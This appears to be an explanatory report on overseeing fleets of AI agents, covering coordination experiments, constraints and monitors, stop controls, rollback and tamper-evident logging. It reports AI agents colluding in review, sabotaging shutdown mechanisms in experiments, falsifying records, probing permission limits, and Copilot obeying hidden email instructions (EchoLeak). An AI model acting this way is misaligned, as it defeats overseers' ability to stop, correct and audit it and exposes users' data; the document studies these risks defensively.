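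When two agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had to add one feature, the pair succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that had to add both. Exchanging messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't make the pairs more successful. Agents sent vague or late messages, failed to answer questions and didn't do what they had said they would. A few pairs did divide the work sensibly.

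In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 155 pairs of requests from users who might not know about each other. Some pairs were contradictory, meaning the obvious solutions clashed, but one solution could satisfy both users. For example, one user might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants the option to sort it in reverse. Other pairs were complementary, meaning the two pieces of code had to work together.

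| Success rate | Contradictory requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two Opus 4.8 agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| One agent with both requests, average for open-weight models | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other, average for open-weight models | 19% | 53% |

Agents that took turns on the same code succeeded in about half of cases. Taking turns would be slow in a large fleet, since an agent in a fleet of 100 might have to wait for 99 others. Letting agents message each other recovered only a small part of the lost performance and increased costs. The agents usually discussed the right subject, but some read messages too late or didn't follow the design they had agreed on.

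Agents might benefit more from better information than from additional conversation. Xia and colleagues changed functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while an agent wrote code that relied on them. When the agent didn't know about the change, the combined code failed in 97% of 108 runs. A short, accurate message about the completed change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. The researchers generated these messages from changes they had planned, so agents' own messages may be less useful. Still, the result suggests that a deployer should have software notify agents when someone merges a change to code the agents are using.

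All three experiments used tasks designed to make conflicts likely, so their failure rates don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues also tested agents on 417 pairs of real Django changes and found only one such failure in 834 runs. People had already reviewed the original changes and probably removed most of the conflicts.

An early version of that test found many more failures, mostly false ones, because it ran more tests on the combined code than on each change alone. Faults that one change already had therefore looked like conflicts between the two. A deployer that wants to measure conflicts in its own fleet should run the same tests on each change separately and on both together.

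These experiments mainly concern miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals interfere with each other. Agents can also have conflicting goals. One agent may have to free up disk space while another has to keep every backup. Better communication won't resolve this, so someone with authority over both agents has to decide which goal takes priority.

Collusion is the opposite problem, because the agents cooperate too well. A reviewing agent might approve another agent's faulty work in return for the same favour. The deployer can make this harder by giving the reviewer the work but no way to contact its author, and by adding tests that neither agent can change. But a reviewer that can't ask for clarification may reject more good work.

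Errors can also spread without any agreement between agents. Suppose one agent writes in a shared file that a folder is unused, and ten others rely on that note. Copies of the same model are likely to accept the same plausible mistake. The deployer can record which agent wrote each note and when, and require agents to check that a note is still correct before they delete anything based on it. These checks take time, but they prevent agents from deleting a folder because of a wrong note.

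### Constraining agents or monitoring them

Some people argue that deployers should constrain agents instead of monitoring them. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database can't delete it, however persuasive its reasoning or an attacker's instructions. A constraint acts before any harm occurs, needs no reviewer and doesn't depend on a monitor detecting the harmful action. The argument gets stronger as agents become more capable. Anthropic's summary of a May 2026 post on containment treats the central engineering question as how to cap the damage agents could do (RSS Parrot, *Anthropic Engineering Blog*).

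Srikumar and Nguyen object that constraints cover only foreseen failures. The pricing example supports this objection, because neither agent exceeded its permissions and no reasonable limit on those permissions would have prevented the fault. But the objection goes too far, because the deployer has to foresee only the kind of harm, not its cause. A $500 spending cap, for example, limits the loss from a misread invoice, a planted instruction or a cause that nobody has thought of.

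Tight constraints also prevent useful work, which is the more serious problem. If permissions wrongly blocked 1% of the example fleet's calls, that would be 18,000 calls an hour. The teams that own the agents would soon ask for broader permissions.

Constraints and monitors work best together. In the example fleet, a monitor with 80% recall misses about four of the 18 harmful calls an hour. If permissions made 12 of those calls impossible, the monitor would miss only about one. But it would still raise 7,200 false alerts, so only one alert in 1,500 would be genuine, down from one in 500.

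The deployer can avoid this by also using constraints to reduce the number of calls the monitor has to check. Suppose 90% of calls happen in sandboxes where they can't do serious harm, and the monitor checks only the rest. If all six remaining harmful calls are among the calls it checks, false alerts fall to 720 an hour and about one alert in 150 is genuine.

Refused calls are also useful evidence for a monitor. A single refusal may only mean that an agent misunderstood its permissions, but if an agent tries ten ways around the same limit, the deployer should pause it until someone finds out why.

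## Pausing, stopping and undoing what agents do

A deployer that finds a problem can do anything from holding one tool call to shutting down the whole fleet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends having ways to slow an agent down, pause it, isolate it, and shut it down completely. The controls should run outside the agent so that it can't tamper with them, and deployers should decide in advance how serious a problem must be to trigger each response.

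### Who can stop what

The table shows one way to divide the authority.

| Response | When it fits | Who can order it | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one call | The call looks harmful but the rest of the task looks normal | Any supervisor | Yes |
| Remove a tool | The agent misuses the tool, or the tool has a fault | Any supervisor | Yes, if the agent exceeds a set limit |
| Pause an agent | The agent keeps trying to get around a limit | Any supervisor | Yes |
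| Revoke its credentials | An attacker may control the agent, or a pause doesn't work | Any supervisor or the security team | Yes, if the evidence is clear |
| Stop every agent on one model version | Several agents show the same fault | The supervisor in charge of the shift | A pause only |
| Shut down the fleet | Nobody can tell which agents have the fault, or the monitors have failed | A senior manager on call, or the shift supervisor if the manager doesn't answer | A short pause only |

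Software can take the narrow steps alone because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Wider stops interrupt more harmless work, so a person should decide whether to end the tasks. But people often hesitate to stop things. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. It is therefore safer for software to pause the agents first and then ask a person whether to resume.

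The person who notices a danger may not be the one who can stop it. After a 2012 refinery fire, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A deployer could similarly let the teams that own agents, and outsiders who report harm, recommend a shutdown to the shift supervisor.

Revoking an agent's credentials works even if the agent keeps running, because other systems then refuse its calls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which this also invalidates the credentials of all the agent's sub-agents. However, some servers accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the deployer has revoked it. With a 30-minute token, an agent in the example fleet could make up to 30 more calls to such a server.

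Stop commands also need protection from impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's. Supervisors should therefore send stop commands to the software that runs the agent, which can check the sender's identity, and not to the agent as a chat message.

### The cost of a ten-minute delay

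Suppose ten minutes pass between an alert and a stop. One agent in the example fleet makes 10 more calls in that time. If 1% of the fleet shares the fault, 300 agents make 3,000 more calls. In general, the number of calls is

agents with the fault × calls per agent per minute × minutes of delay

If the fault makes one call in 50 harmful, 60 of the 3,000 calls are harmful. An automatic pause after one minute would reduce that to six.

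Pausing 300 agents for ten minutes loses 50 hours of their work, and pausing the whole fleet for that long loses 5,000. Suppose a harmful call does 1,000 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. A pause is then worthwhile if more than about one call in 1,000 would be harmful. If there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, the expected share of harmful calls is one in 500, so the deployer should pause the 300 agents before anyone has confirmed the fault.

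### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial markets have the longest experience with software that acts too fast for people to follow. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened when a large broker couldn't stop its software quickly.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. On 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, which is three times the rate at which the example fleet makes tool calls. Knight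 lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within about a second.

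Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so Knight's technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. A deployer should stop a faulty group of agents before trying to repair it, and shouldn't assume that the previous version is safe.

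An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have pre-trade controls, which check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block orders that would exceed a preset limit on the firm's total exposure, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls each year. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate, with faulty wording, less than five months before the loss, but this could not replace testing whether the software would actually stop.

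Deployers can use the same kinds of control. Software can cap how much money an agent spends and limit the number of payments it makes to what the task requires. For example, an agent with 200 invoices to pay should not be able to make a 201st payment.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges also pause the whole market when prices fall sharply. In the United States, these circuit breakers halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index drops 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% drop ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

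The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, once just a second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA and advisers from financial firms, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. The halts gave traders time to think, but the index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days.

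Other research on trading halts is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile just after the March 2020 halts, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market overall. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that halts on two days in January 2016 failed to stabilise prices and contributed to volatility.

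The prospect of a halt can also affect trading. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model and market data to show that volatility and trading rise sharply as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, reports that in March 2020 traders instead tended to hold back just before the halts. The effect may depend on the market and on where regulators set the trigger.

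If agents can see that a shared budget is about to run out, they could rush to spend what is left, producing a magnet effect. A deployer could reduce this risk by hiding the remaining amount from them or by slowing their spending gradually as the limit approaches.

The exchanges' data services test the halts four times a year. Deployers should test their own stops regularly too, including the restart.

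### Faults shared by a whole type

A regulator may have to stop machines that seem to be working well. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, the FAA grounded the model in the United States in March 2019. In both crashes, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of wrong data from a single sensor. Most 737 MAX aircraft had flown without an accident, but they all had the same software. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

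If several agents on one model make the same dangerous mistake, the deployer can likewise use its register to pause every other agent on that model version. Unlike the FAA, it can do this within seconds. It can then test copies of the agents in a sandbox to find out whether the model caused the mistake. If a tool or web page caused it, the deployer can restrict that instead and let the agents resume.

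A company can limit a stop to particular users or agents only if its records identify them. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it didn't fully restore access until 1 July. A deployer that depends on one model should therefore test in advance whether its agents can do essential work with another.

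### When stopping is dangerous

Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because a sudden stop may cause the leak or explosion they want to prevent. Some agents' tasks also have to be stopped in a set order, for the same reason.

Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 invoices. For each one, it sends the payment to the bank and then marks the invoice as paid. A supervisor stops it after it has sent payment 412 but before it has marked the invoice. The bank has made 412 payments, but the company's books show only 411. If another agent continues from the books, it will pay invoice 412 a second time. Stopping 300 such agents at once could cause up to 300 double payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists such duplicated actions after a restart as a known type of failure.

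Two precautions help prevent an agent that is interrupted while paying invoices from paying one twice. The agent's software can give each payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects a second payment with the same number. It can also save a checkpoint, a record of what the agent has finished, after each invoice. A supervisor can then choose between pausing the agent at the next checkpoint and stopping it immediately. Waiting for the checkpoint is better if the payments are correct and the supervisor only wants to ask a question, but an immediate stop is better if the payments are going to a fraudster, even though someone will have to compare the books with the bank's records.

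A database migration, in which an agent moves records to a new system, needs a different precaution, called a staged commit. If the agent deletes each old record after moving it, stopping halfway leaves neither database complete. In a staged commit, the agent copies every record while the old database stays in use. Software then checks the copy and switches to the new database in a single step. Until the switch, the deployer can stop at any time and discard the copy. Afterward, customers' new orders go into the new database, and going back to the old one would lose them.

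### What can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the changes it has made in the world. A deployer can always remove text from the context and resume from an earlier point, but this doesn't bring back a deleted file. How much damage the deployer can repair depends on the action.

| Action | Possible repair | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete an internal file | Restore a saved copy | Save the copy first |
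| Change a database record | Restore the old value and correct any work that relied on the new one | Record the old value |
| Make a payment | Ask for the money back | Hold large payments for approval |
| Send an email | Send a correction | Delay sending |
| Leak confidential data | Limit further access, but not recall copies | Block the call |

*Parallax* (2026) proposes that software automatically save a copy of anything an agent is about to overwrite or delete. It also recommends that a person approve irreversible actions outside the organisation. Where there are too many to approve, briefly delaying the less serious ones can leave time to cancel them. If every outgoing email waits 15 minutes and acting on an alert takes 10, the deployer can cancel any email that a monitor flags in the first five minutes.

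A payment or email needs a compensating action, an action that offsets it, such as a refund or a correction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains how database engineers use compensating actions in a method called a saga. They divide a long job into small steps and pair each with a compensating action. If step four fails, the software compensates for steps three, two and one, in that order.

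Researchers have adapted sagas for agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions before the work starts, while STRATUS records what agents do and has a separate agent undo it. *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that SagaLLM's model can make mistakes in the repair. For common tools, it is safer for programmers to write and test the compensating actions in advance.

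Undoing one agent's work can also disrupt another's, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. If one agent sets a wrong price and another sends invoices based on it, restoring the price leaves the invoices wrong. Only 27 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

Supervisors also need to know which effects an "undo" button can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that previews a rollback and marks the effects that software can't reverse, so that nobody assumes they've been undone.

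### Whether kill switches and rollback can work

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollback will be effective for autonomous agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. Rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

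The first objection is weaker for limits on harm because they, like other constraints, work whatever causes the harm. At Knight, a working limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading even though nobody had foreseen that a technician would miss a server. A supervisor can also stop an agent for a reason nobody wrote down. But limits work only for harm that software can measure, so a spending cap doesn't detect an agent that gives customers bad medical advice.

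Rollback doesn't work for irreversible actions, so the only safeguard is to check or delay them before they happen. For other work, the deployer can define a safe state for each task, such as "the old database is still in use". This is much harder for an agent that may take on any task, which is another reason to limit what each agent does.

A capable agent might also resist being stopped. In an experiment that Perez cites, with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was part of their standing instructions. The situations were artificial, but the rate was still about 16% in a test with more realistic, harmless scenarios. That is too high for a deployer to rely on the agent's cooperation.

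Perez replies that people can stop the software that carries out a model's tool calls, or cancel its credentials, whatever the model writes. This is convincing as long as the agent can't change the controls or obtain other credentials. If it can, someone else may have to stop it. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

The law leaves many decisions about suspending agents to deployers. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe state, and requires deployers to suspend a system that may pose a serious risk. According to Perez, the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may run again.

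A deployer should decide in advance who can restart agents. The team that owns them may be in a hurry, so the shift supervisor should first confirm that someone has found the cause and tested the repair. Restarting in stages limits the harm if the repair doesn't work. If the deployer restarts 300 of the 30,000 agents and watches them for ten minutes, a remaining fault can affect at most 3,000 calls, compared with 300,000 if the whole fleet restarts at once.

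## Recording what each agent did

Deployers can find out why an agent caused harm only if they kept a record of what it did. Aviation has kept comparable records for decades, and has repeatedly expanded them after accidents in which investigators lacked information they needed.

### What flight recorders store

Large airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020), the flight data recorder has to store at least 88 kinds of measurement, called parameters, for the last 25 hours of operation. Most store far more. Airbus' *What is a black box and how does it work* (2024) reports about 100 recorded parameters for the early A300B2 and about 3,500 for the A350. The voice recorder has a channel for each pilot, one for another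 crew member, and one for a microphone that picks up cockpit sounds. Investigators can use these sounds to work out how fast the engines were turning or when the crew lowered the landing gear.

Regulators set the minimum data that a flight data recorder must capture. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the current US rule, lists the required parameters, so investigators know what to expect from any airliner, whoever built it. To make sure recorders survive a crash, the international standard requires them to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and 30 days under 6,100 metres of water. FAA's *14 CFR 121.343* requires the flight data recorder to run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, so pilots can't choose which parts of a flight to keep.

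US rules used to require cockpit voice recorders to keep only the last two hours of audio. In July 2017, an Air Canada airliner nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where other airliners were waiting. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had recorded over it. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) now requires 25 hours on new aircraft. The longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft, while replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000 for the equipment alone.

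Even a 25-hour recording may be too short. Investigators learned of the San Francisco incident 46 hours after it happened, so a 25-hour recorder would have kept the landing only if the aircraft had been switched on for 25 hours or less in that time.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, a chronology by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the aircraft automatically transmitted its position and 24 maintenance messages in its last minutes. Within days, investigators learned from these messages that the aircraft's speed measurements had disagreed with one another, but the messages didn't show how the crew had responded.

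Search teams found the wreckage in April 2011, 3,900 metres down, and recovered the recorders in early May. The BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) says that until then there had been no hope of fully understanding the accident. The recorders revealed this sequence:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Speed readings fail, probably because ice has blocked the sensors, and a copilot takes the controls |
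| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds, while the pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit, and the warning stops within seconds |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

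In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep the aircraft up. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, which stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because the system treated its angle measurements as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning came back.

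Investigators of the Air France 447 crash understood what had happened within hours of reading the recorders, according to BEA (2012), but took much longer to explain why. The recorders hadn't stored what the display in front of the pilot showed. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that they also hadn't stored the commands of the flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose. Investigators had to calculate approximations of both. An agent's log has the same gap if it lists the agent's tool calls but not the text the agent had read.

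The recorders survived partly by luck. They had spent 23 months under water, but the water was cold and contained little salt. Recorders of the same type from a crash off the Comoros were badly corroded after only weeks in warmer, saltier water. A deployer can avoid this risk by keeping a copy of each agent's log elsewhere.

### Learning from uneventful flights

Airlines also analyse data from flights on which nothing went wrong. International standards require this for large airliners, and in the United States airlines do it voluntarily. Aircraft usually store a second copy of the data where mechanics can easily collect it. Software flags every flight that went outside set limits, for example by descending too fast near the ground. Analysts look for patterns, such as an airport where many crews make the same mistake, and the airline changes its training or procedures. Collecting data only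 helps if someone analyses it, and the FAA had not analysed its radar data on close encounters near Washington.

A deployer could do the same by flagging every time an agent deletes a file that someone else opened in the past week, even if nobody complains. Near misses are more common than harm, so counting them lets the deployer detect changes sooner. A rise in harmful deletions from four a day to six after an update could easily be chance, but a rise in near misses from 120 a day to 180 would almost certainly not be.

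### What to record about an agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to how developers built the system, the situation it worked in, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The paper identifies the records an investigator needs to tell these causes apart. The last column of the table applies these records to the agent that deleted another team's folder while repairing a sales report.

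| Record | Contents | What it shows | Question about the deleted folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Instructions, everything the agent read, chain of thought, tool calls and results, with times and identifiers | What the agent had to go on and what it did | Did the agent read anything that showed the folder was in use? |
| System documentation | Model version and settings, training methods, recent changes to the model or the software around it | Whether the design or an update made the mistake likely | Did the mistake become more common after an update? |
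| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions, instructions and errors, and its state before and after a call | What the tool could do and what it actually did | Could the tool have warned that another team had opened the folder? |

The activity log should cover each part of the agent separately. Suppose a server returns a long error message and the software around the model cuts off the end before passing on the rest. If the log covered only the model, the agent would seem to have ignored the error. Logging the software too would show that the model never received the end of the message.

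Developers need a record of their changes because even they may not know which one caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Without a list of those changes, an investigator wouldn't know which combinations to test.

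Tool information covers facts that the agent's inputs and outputs may leave out. For example, screenshots from an agent using a browser may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to share data in an earlier session.

This is a lot of sensitive material, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into an incident report from what the developer or deployer keeps in case investigators ask for it. The report would include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The full log and the scaffolding (the software around the model) would stay with the company unless the incident was serious enough to justify access.

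### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data with instructions hidden in an email. The user didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs, a security group, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it.

Ezell and colleagues use the case to test how much public information can reveal about an incident. That information shows that Copilot had access to an inbox that anyone could send text to, and that its software neither filtered out the malicious instructions nor stopped confidential data from leaving. It leaves several questions open.

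| Open question | Record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What wording in an email triggers the failure? | The emails Copilot read, with the prompts its software built from them and its outputs |
| Did Copilot mistake the hidden text for the user's request, or recognise it as an outsider's and obey anyway? | The chain of thought |
| Why did the filters miss it? | Documentation of the filters |
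| Does Microsoft's repair cover similar attacks? | A record of what the repair changed, and access to the repaired system for testing |

The second question matters because the fix depends on the answer. If Copilot couldn't tell whose instructions it was reading, clearer labels on outside text might help. If it could tell and obeyed anyway, labels alone would probably do little, and the developer might have to change how it trains the model.

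A complete log might still not settle this, because a chain of thought doesn't always reflect what drives an action. Investigators could get better evidence by running copies of the system on the same email, with and without the labels. They would need access to the same version of Copilot, which only Microsoft can give them.

### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, and agents did falsify records in July 2026. So the software that carries out the agent's tool calls should write the log and send it to a storage system that the agent has no credentials for. This system should accept new entries but prevent anyone, including the employees who run the agents, from changing or deleting old ones before a set date.

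CSIRO's *RAI Black Box*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, suggests an immutable log as one way to store such evidence. A common way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing even one letter produces a completely different digest, and finding another text with the same digest is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest of the entry before it:

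dₙ = H(entryₙ, dₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and dₙ is the digest of entry n. Suppose the log of the sales-report agent has four entries: read the server's log, list the folders, delete "old_exports" and run the report. Someone later changes "old_exports" in the third entry to "temp". The digest of the changed entry no longer matches the stored one. If the person replaces that digest too, the fourth entry's digest no longer matches, because it depends on the third's.

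The person could get around this by recalculating every digest from the third onwards. The deployer can prevent this by regularly sending the latest digest to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. Anyone can then recalculate the chain and compare the result with the auditor's copy. A match proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered any entry since the auditor received the digest.

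The chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when they were recorded. If faulty software records a deletion as a read, the chain preserves the error. It also doesn't reveal actions that were never logged. It can't stop anyone from destroying the whole log, though the auditor's digest would show that one had existed. If the deployer sends a digest every minute, an intruder could still alter the last minute of entries undetected, which in the example fleet is up to 30,000 calls.

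The deployer can find missing entries by comparing its log with one that someone else keeps. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies should also keep logs when agents use their services. If a bank's records show 413 payments and the agent's log shows 412, either may be wrong, but the deployer knows to check the payments.

Digests take up little space. At 32 bytes each, they would add 0.16% to entries of 20 kilobytes.

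### Why a replay may turn out differently

If investigators rerun a copy of an agent from just before a mistake, it may not repeat the mistake, for several reasons.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. The deployer can record the settings that control this, including the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices. Rerunning the model with the same settings may still produce different text, because processors that handle many requests together may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the choice between two almost equally likely words, and everything after that word may then differ.

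If a replay matches each original call with 95% probability, it will reproduce ten calls in a row only about 60% of the time. Investigators therefore need many replays. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of replays, investigators who run 100 have a 63% chance of seeing it. Not seeing it doesn't prove that the log is wrong.

The agent's surroundings also change. A web page that contained planted instructions on Monday may be harmless or gone by Friday, so the log has to store the text the agent received, not just the address. During the replay, software should return the stored results instead of calling the real tools. This also prevents the copy from sending an email or making a payment a second time. But if the copy makes a call that the original didn't, investigators have to simulate the result because none was stored.

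Finally, the model may no longer be available. Developers retire old models, sometimes within a year or so of releasing a replacement, and a newer version may not make the same mistake. A deployer that runs a downloadable model can keep a copy. Other deployers depend on the developer, so their contracts could require the developer to keep retired models available for investigations. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for investigators, on the developers' premises or through a special connection.

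### Whether full logging is practical

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical because of the cost of storing and processing the data, so they advise companies to log less. We can test this claim on the example fleet.

Assume that each tool call, with the reasoning before it and the result after it, adds 20 kilobytes to the log, or about ten pages of text. The fleet makes 43.2 million calls a day, so

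43.2 million × 20 kilobytes = 864 gigabytes a day

or about 26 terabytes in 30 days. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing 30 days of logs would cost about $650 a month, or two cents per agent. Three copies in different places would cost less than $2,000.

The deployer can easily store much more than it needs to. If the software logs the whole history of a task again at every call, a task of 60 calls takes up about 30 times as much space as logging only what was new. The monthly cost would rise to about $20,000. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen also produce many screenshots. If every call added a 500-kilobyte screenshot, the log would grow by more than 22 terabytes a day. The deployer could compress the screenshots or delete them sooner than the text.

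Reading the log costs far more than storing it. Twenty kilobytes of text is about 5,000 tokens, so the fleet would produce 216 billion tokens a day. Having a small model read all of them at an assumed 10 cents per million tokens would cost $21,600 a day, or about $650,000 a month, which is 1,000 times the cost of storing the text. The deployer already pays part of this if monitors check calls as they happen, but afterwards it can leave most of the log unread until something goes wrong.

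The claim is therefore wrong about storing text but right about analysing all of it. Sampling makes sense for routine analysis but not for the record, because a deployer can decide later what to read but can't go back and record what it left out. If it logs one task in 1,000, it will have a record of only about one incident in 1,000.

Privacy is a better reason to log less. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, agents check a bank's new clients, so a full log would contain identity documents and credit histories. Cheaper storage makes this problem worse by removing a reason to delete data. Logs may also contain passwords and keys, which the software should remove before storing an entry.

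Pilots raised similar objections to longer voice recordings. When the FAA consulted the public, 37 of the 114 submissions mentioned privacy. Some warned that employers could misinterpret conversations, and that pilots who feared this would speak less openly in the cockpit, which could cause accidents. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences. But it doesn't control what airlines do with recordings they hold.

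Employees who give agents instructions have reason to share this concern, since the log shows what they asked for and when. A deployer could promise not to use the log to judge their performance, and could limit who can read it. Chan and colleagues distinguish summary statistics, records without names and records that identify people, and propose giving each reader no more than their purpose requires. An analyst who counts near misses needs only statistics. An investigator may need names, and could be required to get approval from someone independent first.

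### How long to keep it

A log is useful only if it still exists when someone discovers the harm. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach by its agents, so a victim that kept its logs for only 30 days would have deleted the evidence by then.

Developers keep data for different periods. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar system for agents, with a standard period for everything and a longer one for agents that handle money or do other high-risk work. An incident should also stop the automatic deletion of any log that may be relevant to it.

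For the example fleet, the deployer could keep every full entry for 30 days and the riskiest 10% for two years. The two-year entries would take up about 63 terabytes. The deployer could also keep a short line for every call for a year, with the time, agent, tool and result. At 500 bytes per line, this adds only 8 terabytes. These lines would show which agent did something, but not why.

Some harm takes longer to appear than any of these periods. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that a user may start a new agent to continue an old one's work, perhaps with the same memory. Investigators may then have to combine logs from several agents, including some that stopped running long before.

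OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store their data unless the law requires it. This protects confidential information, and customers can still keep their own logs. But if the customer gets only a summary of the chain of thought and the developer deletes the original, nobody can examine the original after an incident. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases, and suggest that developers be strict about who qualifies for these contracts.

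People may have a legal right to have their data deleted, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The deployer can solve this by storing the text separately and putting only its digest in the chain, so that it can delete the text and leave the digest. If the text is short, such as a name, someone could still guess it by calculating the digests of many names until one matches. Adding a long random number to each text before calculating its digest prevents this, as long as the deployer deletes the number together with the text.

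### Shared formats

An investigation may involve logs from a deployer, a model developer and several companies whose services the agent used. If each company's logs use different names and structure, investigators have to translate the logs before they can put events in order. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common format that shows which model and tools an agent used and what data it accessed, with rules on access and deletion built in.

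Many of the methods for recording what agents do come from ordinary software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a widely used format for recording how a request moves through a system. In this format, a trace records a whole task and consists of spans, one for each step. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the step that caused it, a start and end time, and further details. OpenTelemetry also defines standard names for details about AI, such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens.

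In the sales-report task, the trace would contain a span for each model run and each tool call. If the agent started a helper to search the logs, the helper's spans would point back to the call that started it. Investigators could then follow the spans from a deletion back to the original request, even if several agents had taken part.

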